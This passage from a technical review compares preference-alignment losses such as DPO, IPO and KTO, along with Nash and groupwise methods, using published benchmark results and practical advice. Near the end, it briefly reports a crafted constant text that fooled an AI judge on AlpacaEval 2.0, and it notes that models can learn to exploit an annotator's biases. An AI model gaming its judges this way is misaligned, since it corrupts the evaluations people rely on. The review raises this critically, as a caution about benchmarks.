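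To reach this rate, they replace the two-player game with one for k + 1 players. Each player submits a policy that writes one response, and a player wins if the user strictly prefers that player's response to all the others. If everyone uses the same policy, each player wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. At equilibrium no player can win more often by switching policies, so no rival can beat k samples from the equilibrium policy more than 1/(k + 1) of the time.

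For two samples in the example, C drops out because B always does at least as well. A player who submits A wins if the user belongs to the majority and both opponents submit B. A player who submits B wins if the user belongs to the minority and both opponents submit A. With a for the probability of A, the two chances are equal when

0.6 · (1 − a)² = 0.4 · a²,

which gives a = 0.55. A user shown two samples from this policy does at least as well as with any single rival response 88% of the time, compared with 60% for the Nash policy.

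The extra variety is a disadvantage if the system shows only one response. Cai and Zheng then guarantee a rate of only 1/(k + 1) for a policy trained for k samples, which is one third when k is two. They also have no general proof that self-play reaches the equilibrium when there are more than two players.

### Rules for groups and individuals

Another option is to give different people different responses. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) consider the case where a user's groups are known, for example from account settings. If the groups do not overlap, developers can solve a separate game for each. Overlapping groups are harder because a person in several groups still gets only one policy, and ten groups can combine in up to 1,024 ways.

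Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF) keeps a lottery for each group. It combines the lotteries of the current user's groups, then updates them from that user's single comparison. With enough data, the result meets the optimal distortion bound for every group at once, and the amount of data required grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. If the members of a group share a favourite that the KL constraint allows, the distortion for that group approaches 1.

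Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. In the worst-served group, the average distortion was 1.08 for GLHF and 1.28 for Nash learning. Both are far below the worst-case bounds, which suggests that populations with distortion near those bounds are rare, at least when the preferences are about coffee.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, start from each person's own utilities instead of pooled comparisons. They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of each action. For a choice z between two actions, let α_z be the difference in features, θ_n the weights of person n, and p_z the probability that the model takes the first action. The model's impact is

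ψ = E[α_z · (p_z − 1/2)],

and person n's gain over random choice is the inner product of θ_n and ψ. Everyone's gain is therefore a linear function of the same vector, and the set of achievable impacts is convex. Maximising average utility with a limit on the harm to any person or group becomes a standard optimisation problem.

In a simple version of the joke example, if the majority values B at 0.2, always answering A gives the highest average utility, 0.6, but gives the minority zero utility. A limit on harm could require that everyone get at least 0.3 on average. The best policy under that limit answers A 70% of the time and B 30%, which lowers the average utility only to 0.576.

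Wojtowicz and colleagues also analyse random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences. In the example, it answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, which matches the split in people's first choices. The equilibrium policy can't reproduce that split. Nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, because a report matters only when the rule picks the person who made it. But if everyone has a different favourite and the same excellent second choice, random dictatorship never gives that compromise.

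Under another rule in the paper, people vote separately on each decision between two actions. They gain nothing by exaggerating here either, since a vote records only which action a person prefers, but this also means the rule doesn't account for how much people care.

The rules that limit harm require information about how strongly individuals feel, which a single anonymous comparison per person doesn't provide. For example, such data look the same whether everyone is indifferent between two responses or two equal groups have strong opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish the types of people in a population. The time a person takes to choose can also give some information about how strongly they feel.

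## Comparisons of the methods under equal conditions, and their use

Most results in the earlier sections come from papers that introduced the winning method. The researchers had more reason to tune the new loss than the old one, and they often changed the data or the sampling at the same time. There are fewer independent comparisons, but several from 2025 and 2026 use the same models and data for every method.

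### When every loss gets the same tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight losses, including DPO and IPO, on fixed sets of preference pairs. For each loss they tried at least six values of τ (β in the paper), usually with three or four learning rates, and compared the best runs. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

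DPO and IPO performed almost equally. On Reddit summaries, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 91.2% of the time after DPO and 91.4% after IPO, a difference well within the margin of error of about 2.5 points for 500 summaries. On six mathematics tests, which need no AI judge, a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters averaged 22.2% with supervised fine-tuning alone, 30.2% with DPO and 30.0% with IPO. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the averages were 24.0%, 32.8% and 32.3%. Each loss therefore added about eight points on these tests, and the DPO and IPO averages differed by at most half a point.

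The best-scoring settings help to explain this. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback, the best τ was 0.003 for DPO and 0.001 for IPO, which makes IPO's target for the log-ratio gap, 1/(2τ), equal to 500. When the gap is far below this target, the squared loss is nearly linear, so it pushes every pair with almost the same force. At a gap of 50, the push still has 90% of its initial strength, and DPO's has 93%. The two losses behave differently only when the gap is much larger. Tuning for the highest score therefore largely removes IPO's limit on each comparison, which was the reason for using it. On the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, the best τ for IPO was 0.05, which gives a target of 10, and the two losses still scored about the same.

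A clearer difference appeared between pairwise losses, which compare two responses, such as DPO and IPO, and pointwise losses, which treat each response separately. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested four of each. On the 8B Llama and a 7B Mistral model, all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise losses on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. If the kind of loss made no difference, a split this clean would occur by chance once in 70 times. On mathematics with the larger Qwen model, the pairwise losses averaged 31.5% to 32.8% and the pointwise losses 30.8% to 31.0%. With the smaller Qwen model the ranges overlapped, and on the 3B Llama the results were mixed.

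KTO was not among the eight, but one of the separate losses, APO-Zero, is nearly the same thing. For a preferred response with implied reward r_w and a rejected one with r_l, its loss is

−σ(τ · r_w) + σ(τ · r_l).

Up to a constant, APO-Zero's loss is KTO's loss on a split pair with equal weights and the reference point z0 set to 0. APO-Zero had the highest win rate on summaries, at 92.6%, but scored about two points below DPO on mathematics with both Qwen models. Splitting existing pairs may therefore reduce performance on harder tasks.

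Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest a reason. A loss that depends on the difference between two scores does not change when both scores rise by the same amount. A loss that treats each response separately does change, so some of the training goes into shifting the general level of scores for a prompt, which does not improve the ranking. They expect this to matter most on tasks of medium difficulty, where the model has enough capacity to shift the level but not enough to learn the harder rankings as well. They tested the idea on very small networks, and their conclusions cover only fixed datasets, not training on fresh responses.

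### One setting for every loss

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) kept τ at 0.1 and used the same learning rate and batch size for every loss, so the results show what happens when a developer swaps one loss for another without retuning. Li trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models on preference pairs made from the models' own answers to the training problems of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, next to the tuned results on mathematics from Gorbatovski and colleagues.

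| Study and model | DPO | IPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B, six tests | 30.2% | 30.0% | – |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 14B, six tests | 32.8% | 32.3% | – |
| Li, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, GSM8K | 34.0% | 34.5% | 33.8% |
| Li, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 49.1% | 52.2% | 51.2% |
| Li, Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 83.9% | 81.4% | 80.2% |

IPO leads DPO by three points at 1.5 billion parameters and trails it by more than two at 7 billion. At the smaller size, the standard deviation across three training runs was only 0.6 points for DPO and 0.2 for IPO, but it was 2.3 points in a separate batch of five DPO runs. Three runs are evidently too few to measure the noise, so IPO's lead at this size is uncertain. Nobody measured the variation between runs at 7 billion.

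The separate batch compared DPO with 19 other losses, including IPO, KTO and SPPO, with five runs each. None was significantly better than DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons. However, with this much variation, a loss would have needed a lead of about six points to be significant, so the comparison could have missed smaller improvements. ORPO, which combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference loss, led by 4.1 points, which was not significant. Only SimPO, which drops the reference policy and averages log-probabilities over tokens, differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points worse.

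At 7 billion parameters, SimPO had the best score, 85.8%. Li attributes the reversal to scale, but formatting explains part of it. Before this training, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the right answer 62.9% of the time, but gave it in the format the grader expected only 10.7% of the time. Teaching the format can therefore raise a model's score on such a test by many points. On MATH, a harder benchmark, five training methods that differed by 19 points on GSM8K scored within 0.54 points of each other.

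The same settings also don't suit every loss equally well. KTO's developers recommend a learning rate about five times the one Li used. Tuning KTO fairly would also take more runs because, as *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) points out, it has three settings of its own where IPO has one. Testing six values of τ with four learning rates takes 24 runs for IPO. For KTO, a grid of the same size that also tried three ratios between the weights for good and bad examples would take 72.

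### KTO and DPO on chat, culture and code

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three small models on versions of UltraFeedback with six methods. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. On MT-Bench, SmolLM3 averaged 4.70 out of 10 with both DPO and KTO. Llama 3.2 scored 6.45 with DPO and 6.31 with KTO, and Qwen3 scored 7.39 with DPO and 7.28 with KTO.

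These figures are weak evidence about which method is better, because neither moved any model by more than 0.14 from its starting score. Each average covers 80 judged answers. If individual scores have a standard deviation of two points, the standard error of an average is 0.22, larger than any of these differences. The only large change came from ORPO, which cut Llama's score from 6.33 to 2.12. Gorbatovski and colleagues found ORPO among the best losses after tuning, so the drop probably came from the settings.

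Sinha and colleagues mainly studied the models' internal activations, training a simple classifier on them to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. KTO made the two easier to separate, while DPO made them harder to separate in Llama and Qwen. The researchers attribute KTO's result to its loss aversion, although its standard weights treat good and bad examples equally. The internal difference had no visible effect, at least on MT-Bench.

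Larger gaps appeared in a test of cultural knowledge. In *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026) built about 31,000 training pairs, half in English and half in Arabic, that contrast preferred and discouraged behaviour in 22 Arab countries. GPT-4o scored the trained models' answers from 1 to 5.

| Model | DPO, English | KTO, English | DPO, Arabic | KTO, Arabic |
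|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 | 3.89 | 3.59 | 3.42 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.41 | 4.55 | 4.02 | 4.38 |
| Jais 7B | 4.53 | 3.69 | 4.31 | 3.77 |

On the judged scores, DPO was far ahead on Jais, a model adapted for Arabic, but KTO was ahead on Qwen. Liang and colleagues tested whether each method differed significantly from the untrained model, but did not test the methods against each other. They also gave Jais and Qwen a multiple-choice test of 992 questions per language, with a margin of error of about three points. On that test, DPO's lead on Jais shrank to 0.9 points in English, and KTO was 1.6 points ahead in Arabic. Both results can be right, because choosing a suitable behaviour from a list is a different skill from writing about it. But the choice of loss seems much more important from the judged scores alone.

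DPO had the higher multiple-choice score in 10 of 12 comparisons across two models, two languages and three sets of training data. Only one of those leads exceeded 2.5 points.

Code seems well suited to KTO, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, extended KTO by testing each function in a program separately and adding a KTO loss for each one, so that one faulty function no longer makes the whole program count as bad. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, this improved on ordinary KTO by 11.5% on BigCodeBench Hard.

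The percentage appears to be relative, and the starting model solved only 5.4% of that benchmark's 148 problems, so the gain may be a single problem. DPO raised the same model's score on HumanEval, another coding benchmark, from 68.9% to 69.5%, which is also one problem. Such results are not enough to rank the methods. More usefully, Nechnech and colleagues found that when an AI judge replaced the tests as the source of labels, it marked too many working functions as faulty, and the trained models got worse.

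### What usually changes along with the loss

A new method often comes with a different training schedule, different data or newly generated responses, and any of these can matter more than its loss function. ORPO originally combined supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. When Gorbatovski and colleagues separated the stages on the eight-billion-parameter Llama, ORPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 14.8% to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. Another loss, ASFT, had no equivalent of τ, and adding and tuning one raised its win rate on Reddit summaries by 43 percentage points.

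Poor tuning can also make a good method look useless. In their study of DNO, Tsai and colleagues used SPPO and online DPO as baselines but tuned only the learning rate. Both performed worse than the untrained model, and the researchers sensibly draw no conclusion about either method.

#### The training data

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on human preferences about Reddit summaries and tested them on news summaries. With Reddit data only, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model beat the reference summaries 38.3% of the time after DPO and 51.1% after KTO. They then built new training pairs for news articles, always marking a larger model's summary as preferred and the reference summary as rejected. With these pairs, the win rates rose to 78.5% for DPO and 83.0% for KTO.

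Supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's summaries alone reached 83.4%, so the preference losses added nothing here. The test also favoured the new data, because it compared the models' summaries with the kind of reference summary they had been trained to reject. The gain also came with less varied answers.

Stronger teachers can also make a method look better than it is in other comparisons. According to Tsai and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from using a weak teacher for fine-tuning and a stronger model as critic. Fine-tuning directly on GPT-4's answers did better than the feedback methods they studied.

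#### Fresh responses

Unlike offline DPO, most of the self-play methods also train on new responses from the current model. Tang and colleagues studied the advantage of such online training in *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (2024). According to a summary by Tsai and colleagues, neither the quality of the offline data nor its coverage of possible responses was enough to explain the gap, and sampling from the current policy seemed to be the deciding factor.

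The experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues isolates the effect of fresh responses most clearly. With the loss and the reward model unchanged, they added about 30 points. The *Humanline* experiments allow a direct comparison with the effect of changing the loss. Moving from offline to online training added 5.1 points for KTO and 6.9 for DPO. Switching from KTO to DPO added 0.7 points offline and 2.5 online.

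Results on code weakly suggest the same effect. Nechnech and colleagues added reference solutions, rewritten by a large Qwen model, to the training data for their smaller Qwen models. Such outside solutions made a DeepSeek model perform worse, so the team trained it only on its own attempts.

Li also ranks online training as more important than the choice of loss, and puts its advantage at about nine points. That figure comes from comparing DPO with a reinforcement-learning method on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions also beat DPO by five points there without any online sampling, so online sampling cannot account for all nine points.

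The newer losses could still help when every method samples online. Online IPO beat online DPO under those conditions, though only on one task and in an experiment run by its developers.

#### The preference model

It is still unclear whether pairwise preference models work better than score models in practice. A fair test would train both kinds of model on the same comparisons, then use each to train the same policy with the same algorithm. The experiments with vector-valued preferences come closest to this, but their results were mixed. INPO made gains with a pairwise model, but that may simply be because the model judged ordinary pairs more accurately.

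### How far to trust AI-judged win rates

Length control deals with only one of the weaknesses of AI judges. According to Tsai and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues showed in 2025 that a system can reach a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 by returning the same specially crafted text for every question.

The text was an attack on the judge, which ordinary training is not meant to produce. Still, the result means that a high win rate alone cannot prove that answers are good. The risk is greatest for methods that optimise against an AI annotator over many rounds, because the model can learn in each round to produce whatever the annotator overrates.

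Judges also favour models trained on data generated by the judge itself or by a model from its family, a bias that Dawei Li and colleagues (2026) call preference leakage. Tsai and colleagues report an average leakage score of about 24% when the judge and the data generator are the same model, and about 3% to 9% when they are different models from one family. These scores use a special index, so one cannot simply subtract them from a win rate. The DNO studies are especially exposed to this bias because GPT-4 models both supplied their training data and judged their results.

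Leakage distorts a comparison less when two losses train on the same data, because both models get some of the advantage. It is more serious when researchers compare their trained model with an outside one. Tsai and colleagues note that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with SimPO scored 44.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, above the 34.4% of the 70-billion-parameter version. They warn that outscoring a larger model from the same family on this benchmark is not in itself evidence of a better algorithm.

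Agreement with humans is a useful but limited check on a judge. Karouzos and colleagues compared GPT-5-nano's choices with those of three people on 60 questions from each of two forums. The model agreed with the people 62% to 80% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 69% to 77% of the time. A judge can match human agreement on ordinary answers and still have weaknesses that a model will learn to exploit in training. Tests with checkable answers avoid this problem, but they can reward formatting instead, as GSM8K shows.

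### Present use and practical choices

Of the published recipes described earlier, Olmo 3 uses DPO and Rufus-Air uses reward-model RLHF. Two recipes are too few to tell how common each method is, especially among companies that publish no details.

The newer losses are at least easy to try. Sinha and colleagues trained KTO and five other methods with TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library. Li released code for 51 algorithms, including IPO, KTO, SPPO and online DPO. DNO is harder to adopt. Tsai and colleagues found no public implementation of its practical version.

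For a fixed set of preference pairs, DPO is a reasonable default. IPO performs about as well after tuning and is worth considering when the distance from the reference policy matters more than the benchmark score, provided τ is large enough to limit that distance. Tuning for either method should include values of τ well below the usual 0.1. The model needs some supervised fine-tuning beforehand, but perhaps not much. In experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, 5% to 10% of 208,000 conversations was enough to reach at least 95% of the final score.

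KTO makes most sense when each response is already labeled good or bad, as with user ratings or software tests. Someone who already has preference pairs gains little by splitting them into individually labeled responses. BCO and RDRO are alternatives for the same kind of data, though their reported leads over KTO may be partly due to the low learning rate used for KTO in those tests.

If the budget allows sampling and new responses can be labelled reliably, refreshing the data is more worthwhile than changing the loss. The data doesn't have to be refreshed at every step. Lanchantin and colleagues did almost as well refreshing it every ten steps. Each prompt may not need many samples either. Tsai and colleagues varied the number from one to seven in their DNO runs, and the length-controlled win rate changed by at most 2.1 points, although a teacher's answer was also always available.

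Nash-MD and the other equilibrium methods require newly sampled responses and a source of direct pairwise judgements. If the labels come from a pointwise reward model, online DPO is the simpler choice.
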